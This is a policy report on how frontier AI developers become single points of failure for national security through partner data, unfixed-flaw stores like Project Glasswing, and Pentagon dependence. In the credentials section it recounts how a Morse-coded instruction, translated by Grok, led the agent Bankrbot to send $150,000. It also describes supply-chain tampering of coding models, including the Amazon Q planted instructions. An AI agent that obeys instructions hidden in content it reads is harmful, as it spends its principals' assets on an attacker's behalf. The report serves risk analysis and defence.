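# AI developers as single points of failure for national security

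## What AI developers know about the organisations they work with

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Governments, banks, hospitals and software makers rent these models to write code, read documents and search their own systems for weaknesses. A developer can therefore do damage by going offline, like any supplier of a widely used service. It also gathers sensitive information about its partners, the organisations that give it access to their code, data or systems, or that depend on its models for their work. Critical infrastructure is, roughly, a system so vital that its loss would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. This section examines whether a developer can become critical infrastructure through what it knows about its partners as well as through the service it sells.

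For the risks that come from what AI developers know, professional advisers are a better comparison than power stations and water mains, which are critical because of what they deliver. A law firm knows which companies its client plans to buy, and a firm that responds to cyberattacks knows the client's network and insurance limits. The State of the Threat's *Weekly Intelligence Brief* (2026), a security newsletter, recounts the case of Angelo Martino, a ransom negotiator who worked for five companies under attack and passed their insurance limits and bargaining positions to the attackers. The five paid a combined $75 million. The harm came entirely from what Martino knew, since the service was never interrupted.

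### Five kinds of partner knowledge

The most dangerous software flaws are those that have not been fixed. A flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know of it or has had no time to repair it. Researchers who find one usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair, or patch, before they publish, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Until the patch is out, the finder holds a working method of breaking into other people's systems, called an exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations the model to secure their software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'*, some of these bugs had gone unpatched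 for decades. Flaws remain dangerous after a patch comes out because many users install it late. Anthropic gives the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had published the patch.

Partners also send source code and documents to the models, because a coding assistant has to read a program to extend it and a model has to receive files to summarise them. The most sensitive case may be the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which hold decades of scientific data that AI companies would like to train on. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that wide sharing would let a thief take valuable data from industry without breaking into a laboratory. The classified weapons systems stay on closed networks. How much a developer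 learns depends a good deal on whose machines the model runs on. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer, Venado, which can keep its material inside the laboratory.

The same is true of stored conversations. GenAI.mil is the AI platform of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department's May 2026 announcement, reports that over 1.3 million personnel had used the platform and typed tens of millions of prompts in five months. One prompt may be harmless, but a few months of prompts from the same headquarters would show what its staff were working on and what they did not know. The announcement does not explain who keeps the prompts or for how long.

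Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let a person or program act inside a system. Organisations now give them to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The State of the Threat describes how, on May 4, 2026, someone asked the chatbot Grok on the social network X to translate a Morse code message that contained an instruction to transfer money. Bankrbot, a separate AI agent with control of a cryptocurrency wallet, treated the translation as a command and sent $150,000. The attacker needed no password because the agent already had permission to spend. The sum was small and no developer was hacked, but an attacker could use an agent's access to a company's email or servers in the same way.

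Finally, developers learn how armed forces and agencies use their models. The best evidence is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allow the companies to receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" and the department's plans for adopting AI. A later amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The papers do not show how much the companies have actually learned. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A developer may therefore understand the military's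 plans and problems well but know little about any single operation.

### Exposure, tampering and loss

A single point of failure is a component whose theft, tampering or outage harms many others that depend on it. An AI developer can fail its partners in three ways: someone copies the secrets it holds (exposure), someone alters its product (tampering), or its service stops (loss).

Suppose a hypothetical company, Northgate, sells medication-ordering software to 300 hospitals. Northgate uses one developer's models to look for flaws in its code and write its updates. The software also has a built-in model that turns doctors' notes into pharmacy orders.

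In an exposure scenario, thieves break into the developer and copy a list of flaws that the model found in Northgate's software last week. Northgate has not finished patching them, so the thieves use the list to enter the hospitals' networks. None of the hospitals has ever dealt with the developer, and most have probably never heard of it.

With tampering, an attacker changes the coding model, or the tool that delivers it, so that the model writes code with a hidden way in. Northgate sends out the update, and the hospitals install it because they trust Northgate. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, meaning an attack that reaches its targets through a trusted supplier. Something similar happened to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in July 2025. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how an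 attacker planted malicious instructions in the official version, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

The simplest failure is the loss of the developer's service. A technical fault, a bankruptcy or a government order could stop it, and hospitals that use it to order drugs would have to go back to paper. In June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

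Loss of service, exposure of secrets and tampering call for different remedies. Customers notice a loss of service within minutes, and it ends when the service returns or they switch to a rival. The harm depends on how quickly and fully they could replace the supplier. Exposure can go unnoticed for months, and nobody can take back a copied secret. A second supplier is the usual protection against loss of service, but it doesn't prevent exposure and may make it more likely, since two companies then hold the secrets. Customers can remove a product that has been tampered with once they know about it, but by then an intruder may already be inside their systems.

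Thieves may also want the developer's own secrets, above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a thief who steals a model that is good at finding flaws could use it to find flaws in partners' software.

### How far US agencies depend on a few developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these companies' models on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), described it as "extensively deployed" there for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis. Amodei has reasons to say so, but the Pentagon also acknowledged its dependence.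 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calling it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

A dispute then tested how easily the department could replace an AI supplier. In February 2026, talks between Anthropic and the department broke down over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department began removing Claude. On September 10, Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish that month. The work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir command platform that the military uses for targeting, had moved months earlier. The department therefore took more than six months to move most of its work off one supplier, even though its leaders badly wanted to. According to Scientific American, this took so long partly because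 staff have to remove each integration separately, and any replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system.

It is harder to say whether the replacements are as good. The only evidence on quality comes from Michael, an official with a decision to defend, who said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. Some of the press reports they cite on the difficulty of the change date from March, so Michael's figure is the better guide to how much work has moved.

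The number of suppliers has grown on paper. On May 1, 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had already held contracts in 2025. Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Microsoft and NVIDIA mainly sell cloud computing, software or chips. The eighth, a start-up called Reflection, had not yet publicly released any model by July, according to a letter from a US senator to the defence secretary (Warren, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military is keeping three of the four frontier developers that had contracts in 2025. Having three makes it less vulnerable to the loss of a supplier than having one would, but more companies now hold military secrets that could be exposed.

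Toh and Mullins also point out that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its means to oversee the models and the data that feed them. It would therefore struggle to tell whether someone had altered a model.

It is unclear how much the military relies on these tools day to day. The department reported in May that GenAI.mil's users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In September, an official told Vincent "I can't build agents" on the platform and said it had no access to the official's inbox. Access may vary between offices, but the number of users or agents is weak evidence that work would stop without the tools.

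Less is public about the intelligence agencies. Poulson, an independent journalist, reports that Anthropic has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023 and that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite the CIA deputy director's disclosure that the agency had used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. The clearest sign that the agencies rely on AI developers is in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which reports that the June restrictions affected parts of the National Security Agency. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and is about as sophisticated a customer as a developer could have.

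Civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies named Microsoft's Copilot in 102 of them and Claude in 25, together about 3.5% of the total. Many entries are older or narrower kinds of AI, and some may run on a frontier model that the agency did not name, so the percentage is a minimum. Even so, it does not suggest that civilian government would stop working if it lost any one developer. Some of the uses are serious, and the think tank Brookings counts 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs that support health and medical services. In *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found that technology chiefs at several agencies were waiting for instructions on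 how to get Mythos for their own networks.

The evidence that government depends on AI developers is strong for classified military work and thin for civilian agencies, and intelligence work is too secret to judge with much confidence. All of this evidence concerns reliance on developers' models, but an agency that could stop using a developer's models tomorrow would still have to worry about what the developer had already learned about it.

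### Whether one well-guarded store is safer than many weak ones

There is a respectable case that concentration improves security. CSIS notes that as the weapons laboratories harden their systems, adversaries have more reason to attack weaker links around them. CSIS takes this as a warning about sharing data with many partners, but it also implies that secrets are safer with a rich company that has a large security team than with Northgate, whose team might be two people. The flaws also existed before anyone listed them, so a developer that finds a hundred and gets ninety repaired has left its partners better off, even though it now holds a list of the other ten. That list may not stay exclusive for long, because OpenAI and Microsoft have released comparable tools for finding flaws, according to Clay of the security company TrendAI.

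Suppose, using invented numbers, that Northgate is one of 300 similar suppliers, that each has a 5% chance per year of having its secrets stolen, and that the developer has a 1% chance per year of having all 300 sets stolen at once. If every supplier keeps its own secrets, thieves take 15 sets in an average year (300 × 0.05). If only the developer holds them, the average is 3 (300 × 0.01), so concentrating the secrets cuts the average loss by 80%.

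However, the developer's copy rarely replaces the supplier's. Northgate still has its own source code and list of bugs, so the average rises to 18. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the developer's help brings each supplier's own risk down from 5% to below 4%. This seems achievable with a model that is good at finding flaws, provided that the suppliers install the repairs.

Averages also leave out timing. When thieves steal from 15 suppliers over a year, hospitals can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, and specialists can go from one incident to the next. If thieves steal from all 300 in the same week, the neighbouring hospitals are affected too and there are too few specialists. The 1% would probably also rise, because a foreign intelligence service that would never target Northgate might spend years trying to get into a company that holds the secrets of 300 suppliers and a defence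 ministry.

Several facts would help to decide the matter, and most of them can be measured. One is how often attackers break into developers compared with the partners they serve, and how much they take each time. Another is whether a developer keeps each partner's material separate, since the argument for concentration is much weaker if one stolen password opens everything. A third is how long flaws stay in the developer's store before software makers fix them and users install the patches. The hardest to measure is how often attackers would have found the same flaws on their own. A stolen list gives them little more than a head start if they would have found most of the flaws within weeks, but it creates a new danger if most would have stayed hidden for years, as some of those that Mythos found had.

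## Project Glasswing and the growing store of unfixed software flaws

Anthropic publishes running totals from Project Glasswing, which it launched on April 7, 2026, to find weaknesses in important software before attackers could use AI to find them. This makes Anthropic the easiest developer to study for how many unfixed flaws such a company holds, and for how long. The totals leave out flaws that partners find in their own code and include many that only a model has suggested, but they are good enough for a rough estimate of how fast the store of unfixed flaws is growing.

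### From a model's suggestion to a published flaw

Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* names eleven of them: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified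 security professionals and created three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Partners use Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software and decide for themselves what to repair. Anthropic uses it to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

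In the open-source scan, the model first produces a candidate, which may be a crash or only a hypothesis about a weakness. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms, giving priority to the serious ones. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges its severity and, if it is real, writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Since October, projects have also been able to sign up for OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them the model's reports before any person has reviewed them. Anthropic offers unreviewed reports because reviewers are in short supply. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

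Maintainers currently have 90 days to repair a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this limit, for reports sent from January 1, 2027, to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. This is sensible, since publishing a flaw that a power company cannot yet repair would help attackers, but it also means that some of the most dangerous flaws will stay secret, and worth stealing, for longest.

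Until Anthropic publishes its record of a flaw, outsiders see only an entry in a public ledger. The entry carries a hash, a string of characters that Anthropic computes from the private record. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the record, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A thief would want the private record, which, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), contains the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it.

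### Found, confirmed, reported and fixed

At the launch in April, Anthropic said about 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. The table compares the open-source totals published on Anthropic's dashboard in May (Anthropic, 2026) with the latest totals, from November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found (candidates from the models) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
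| Confirmed (an outside firm judged the flaw real) | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed (maintainers released a patch) | 97 | 629 |

A row can include flaws that are not counted in the row above it. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, an outside firm had checked only 1,862. The other 3,225 went directly to maintainers and may include false alarms. The two columns also differ slightly in scope, because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November figures also include other Claude models. Anthropic has meanwhile stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates.

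By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May. But 98% of all candidate flaws were still unfixed, almost the same share as at the April launch. The share of reported flaws fixed is the more informative measure, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws nobody has told them about, and many of the candidates may not be flaws.

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had looked at only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic had given priority to the serious-looking ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a security company that has followed the programme closely, cites the case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, curl's developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low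 severity and had yet to assess nine. These were unreviewed reports on a single project, so they do not disprove the 94% figure, but they are a good reason not to apply it to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed.

The 94% figure warrants some caution. Between August 26 and November 2, reviewed findings rose by 1,368 and confirmed findings by 1,433, based on the August figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Confirmed findings could rise more than reviewed ones only if someone changed older verdicts or removed some findings from the total.

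VulnCheck takes a harsher view of the repairs, calling the results a "staggering failure". It relies on the ledger, where Anthropic marks only 217 flaws as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It is unclear why the two differ. The dashboard figure is clearly defined as the number of flaws patched after they were reported, but it may be too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Even by the dashboard's count, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch in November, and many users may not have installed the patches that were available.

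The most sensitive flaws are those that an outside firm has confirmed but Anthropic has not yet reported, because nobody who could fix them knows they exist. In May there were 827 of these with high or critical severity. In November Anthropic wrote that there were "many" but gave no number. Subtracting the 1,862 flaws it had reported after an outside check from the 6,009 confirmed gives an upper limit of 4,147, because the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that someone else had already reported. The real number could be much lower, since in September VulnCheck found only 191 ledger entries still awaiting a report.

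### How repair time sets the size of the store

When flaws are fixed at the same rate as new ones are confirmed, the number of unfixed flaws equals that rate multiplied by the average time to repair, a relation known as Little's law. If reviewers confirm 1,000 flaws a month and each takes three months to repair, about 3,000 are unfixed at any moment. If repairs took one month, the total would be about 1,000.

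Outside firms confirmed 4,283 flaws between May 22 and November 2, or about 800 a month. In May, Anthropic said serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. At that pace, only about 370 confirmed flaws would be unfixed at any given time. If repairs took the full 90 days that maintainers now have, about 2,400 would be.

Both results fall well short of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. The two-week average probably covers only bugs that already had a patch, which would tend to be the easy ones, and it may leave out the time before a flaw is reported. The bigger problem is that Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over this period while maintainers fixed about 100, so the backlog grew by about 550 a month. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of the unchecked reports will turn out to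 be false alarms, which would shorten that time, but probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

Faster repair would greatly reduce the number of unfixed flaws if maintainers could first catch up. With 650 new reports a month, an average repair time of three months would leave about 1,950 flaws unfixed at any given time, and two weeks would leave about 300. But to keep the store from growing, maintainers would have to fix six or seven times as many flaws a month as they do now. Several have told Anthropic that they are short of people, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly. Slower reporting would ease the maintainers' workload but leave more unreported flaws in Anthropic's files.

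Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies having paid staff and not having to coordinate disclosure with volunteers. This suggests that the backlog comes mainly from a shortage of labour in open-source projects, which more funding could partly relieve.

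### What stays with the partners

The flaws that partners found in their own software are not included in the open-source totals, and as a group they may be more dangerous. In the programme's first month, partners found more than 10,000 such flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were that serious. Anthropic has not given a total for how many flaws the partners have fixed.

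Anthropic withholds the details, saying that publishing them early would put users at risk. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects that the company is asking the public to trust it. Both concerns are reasonable. Nobody should publish a working description of an unfixed flaw in a bank's software, but Anthropic could publish how many of the partners' flaws remain unfixed, and for how long on average, without helping an attacker.

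More importantly for the question of single points of failure, Anthropic did not explain in either of its updates on the programme, in May and June, whether it keeps copies of the code that partners scan or of the flaws that the model finds there. It publishes a total, so it must receive counts from partners, but it could do that without holding descriptions of the flaws. A thief who wanted all the partners' flaws would have to break into some 200 organisations if Anthropic keeps nothing, but might need to break into only Anthropic if it keeps everything. The six outside firms must also hold details of the open-source flaws they review, at least while they work on them, so their defences matter as well as Anthropic's.

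### What a stolen list would be worth

Thieves have stolen lists of unfixed flaws before, including from Microsoft. A stolen list loses value as people install patches for the flaws on it. If repairs took two weeks, most of the list would be worthless within a month or two. At present, only about 100 flaws are fixed each month, or about 2% of Anthropic's reported backlog.

Disclosure deadlines also limit how long a thief has exclusive knowledge of the flaws. Once Anthropic publishes a flaw, other attackers can try to exploit it and defenders can take precautions, whether or not a patch exists. Some serious flaws have already passed the current deadline without being published, and in November Anthropic gave their maintainers 30 more days. However, the deadline period starts only when a maintainer receives the report, so the deadlines don't cover flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet reported.

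A stolen flaw is also worth less if other people are likely to find it anyway. Two well-known studies from 2017 estimated how likely that is. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used reports of over 4,300 flaws in popular software such as web browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Part of the gap probably arises because many researchers hunt for bugs in the same browsers, whereas the owners of a private collection have a strong incentive to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

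By either estimate, almost all the flaws on a list of 3,000 would have stayed known only to the list's holder. Others would have found between 45 and 160 of them over three months.

These rates are almost certainly too low now. Anthropic gave rising rediscovery as a reason for shortening its deadlines, and wrote that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". It did not publish a rate. VulnCheck describes one case, a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security company AISLE found and fixed the flaw well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also noticed several ledger entries with a patch older than the report.

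VulnCheck's other evidence is weaker. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that describes the same bug as another of its own findings. Flaws that others already knew about go under "withdrawn", a category of 419 entries that also includes mistakes and edited records. A better measure would be the monthly share of Anthropic's reports that describe a bug the maintainer already knew about, which Anthropic could calculate from maintainers' replies.

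How many flaws others rediscover depends partly on whether Mythos finds ones that other models miss. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better Mythos is at finding them in practice. Schneier goes further and says Mythos is no better at finding flaws than other models. In a separate analysis of flaws published by 21 large companies and software projects, Epoch AI attributes some of the recent increase in published flaws to easier discovery, which fits the view that many organisations can now find them.

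If Epoch's reading is right, a bare list of flaws is becoming less valuable, because a determined attacker could rebuild much of it with another model. Someone who stole the list would still avoid the work of sorting real flaws from false ones, the step that holds up Anthropic's own process. Working exploits would be harder to replace than the list. For wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. That flaw has since been patched. Some people have already gained unauthorised access to Mythos, and an attacker with such access would not need the list.

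There is little sign so far that attackers make much use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to the company and knows of two that attackers have exploited. This is reassuring about the published flaws, most of which defenders had some chance to prepare for. It is much weaker evidence of what a foreign intelligence service would do with several thousand unrepaired flaws, since it could pick the few that suited its targets.

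### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

In late July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, which President Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14409. The Treasury manages it with the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and their repair, and to reduce duplicate scanning, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. At its launch it was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

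Gold Eagle could shrink the store of unfixed flaws if it got the worst ones repaired sooner, or if it stopped five companies from working on the same bug. But a developer that sends in a report presumably keeps its own copy, so Gold Eagle does not reduce risk by dividing the secrets between two places. If the reports contain technical details, Gold Eagle is a second store, and it might become larger than any developer's because it could combine the findings of several companies.

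The extra copy could still be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic holds 3,000 unfixed flaws and has a 1% chance per year of having them all stolen. The expected loss is 30 flaws a year. If a clearinghouse holds the same flaws and runs the same risk, the expected loss doubles to 60, counting each stolen copy. It falls back to 30 if the clearinghouse halves the average repair time, because each store then holds only 1,500 flaws. Gold Eagle would therefore have to speed up repairs a great deal to offset the risk it adds, unless it were much better guarded than the developers or collected much less detail. To prevent duplicate scanning, for instance, it may only need to know who is examining which program.

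Little is public about which of these it does. On July 29, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply to the flaws that companies submit. Companies have good reason to ask about these protections, because the executive order gives the NSA a part in setting up the clearinghouse, and an intelligence agency may prefer some flaws to stay unfixed. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to share its findings.

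### When repairs cause outages

Faster repair carries its own risk, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit the United States within about a week. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide, Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, and the NSA's classified network went down.

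At a House hearing on November 18, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the disruptions were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Officials at the hearing tied them to routine maintenance and patching and ruled out cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

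A rush to repair flaws that AI had found would be much more alarming than routine patching, but the claim that such a rush caused the US outages comes from private conversations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation. The sources said that organisations knew attackers had similar AI tools, so they installed many patches at once, which temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, counters in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the story.

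The story is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it for any particular outage. The volume of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI are causing system failures. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters the day before the hearing that "new technology" was going on top of very old computer systems. That would make failures more likely, whether or not anyone was in a hurry.

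Skipping tests to repair software faster reduces the risk of attack but raises the risk of an outage. If Northgate, the hypothetical maker of medication software, sends 300 hospitals a poorly tested patch, the hospitals could lose their ordering system on the same morning even without an attack. Northgate could limit the damage by updating ten hospitals first and waiting a day, but the other 290 would stay open to attack in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that its shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or temporary workaround with its reports where it can.

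## Thefts of unfixed flaws from Microsoft, Mozilla, F5 and an exploit maker

Large software makers keep private lists of unfixed flaws in their own products. Intruders got into such lists at Microsoft, Mozilla and F5, which sells network equipment and software. These breaches are the closest precedents for the theft of an AI developer's list. In two other cases, one proven and one only suspected, the leak came from people the holder of the flaws had chosen to trust.

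### Microsoft's bug database, 2013

In early 2013 a skilled group of hackers broke into several technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter. They used a flaw in the Java programming language to take over employees' Apple computers and then moved into the company networks. On February 22 Microsoft announced that a similar intrusion had infected "a small number of computers" and that it had no evidence that customer data was affected.

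Menn (2017), in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*, reported for Reuters that the hackers had also entered the internal database in which Microsoft tracked its bugs. This was the most serious part of the breach, and the announcement left it out. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and little more than a password protected it. Menn based the report on separate interviews with five former employees, and Microsoft declined to discuss the incident. Menn does not say how many flaws the hackers took or how long they were inside. Security researchers call the group Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron, and they disagree about whether any government backs it.

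Microsoft tried to find out whether anyone had used the flaws by comparing the dates of later break-ins at other organisations with the dates on which each flaw had entered the database and been patched. According to the former employees, the study found that attackers had used some of the flaws but could have learned about them elsewhere. Microsoft took this as a reason not to tell its customers. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to support a conclusion, and they have the better argument. Microsoft relied partly on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks had started, but a good attack rarely crashes anything, and the computers spies most want to enter, such as those with sensitive government information, are the least likely to send reports.

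Microsoft afterwards separated the database from its main network and required a second proof of identity to open it. The former employees believed that Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months. Two US officials responsible for cyber policy at the time, one at the Pentagon and one at the Department of Homeland Security, told Menn that they had never heard of the theft, which would mean they could not have told agencies to take precautions.

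### Ten open flaws at Mozilla, 2015

Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, published far more about the theft it suffered. Its bug tracker, Bugzilla, is mostly public but hides security problems from all but a few users. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains that an intruder logged in with the password of one of those users, who had apparently reused it on another website that was breached. The intruder had access from September 2014 at the latest, and possibly from September 2013.

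Bugzilla's logs showed that the intruder had opened 185 restricted entries, and when. Of these, 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of the 53 in the released version of Firefox before the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, two stayed unfixed for less than a week after the intruder saw them, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days.

Quick repairs therefore made about four-fifths of the severe entries nearly useless to the thief, but they did not prevent an attack. On August 5, 2015, a Firefox user told Mozilla that an advertisement on a Russian news site was attacking visitors' browsers. Mozilla's *Firefox exploit found in the wild* (2015) describes how the attack searched for sensitive files and sent them to a server that appeared to be in Ukraine. Mozilla released a fix the next day. It later concluded that the attacker had learned of the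 flaw, one of the ten, from Bugzilla. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had used the other nine, but it had learned of this attack only because a user reported it.

On August 27 Mozilla released versions of Firefox that fixed every dangerous flaw the intruder had seen, and on September 4 it told the public about the intrusion. Mozilla (2015) said that it had informed the police and was giving fewer people access to the restricted entries. It also made everyone with access change their passwords and use two-factor login. It did not name a suspect.

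### F5's source code and flaws, 2025

F5's main product, BIG-IP, stands between the internet and an organisation's applications. It distributes incoming traffic and can control who can log in. In a letter to F5, US senator Bill Cassidy wrote that 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, were its customers. BIG-IP's position in the network makes it an attractive target. The UK government's cyber defence centre, the NCSC, warned that an attacker who took over one of these systems could collect the passwords and keys stored in it and move further into the network.

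On August 9, 2025, F5 discovered that what it called a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" was in its systems. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US financial regulator, the intruder had "long-term, persistent access" to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to its engineers' internal knowledge base. The intruder copied parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working on, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. An AI developer may hold these same three kinds of partner information.

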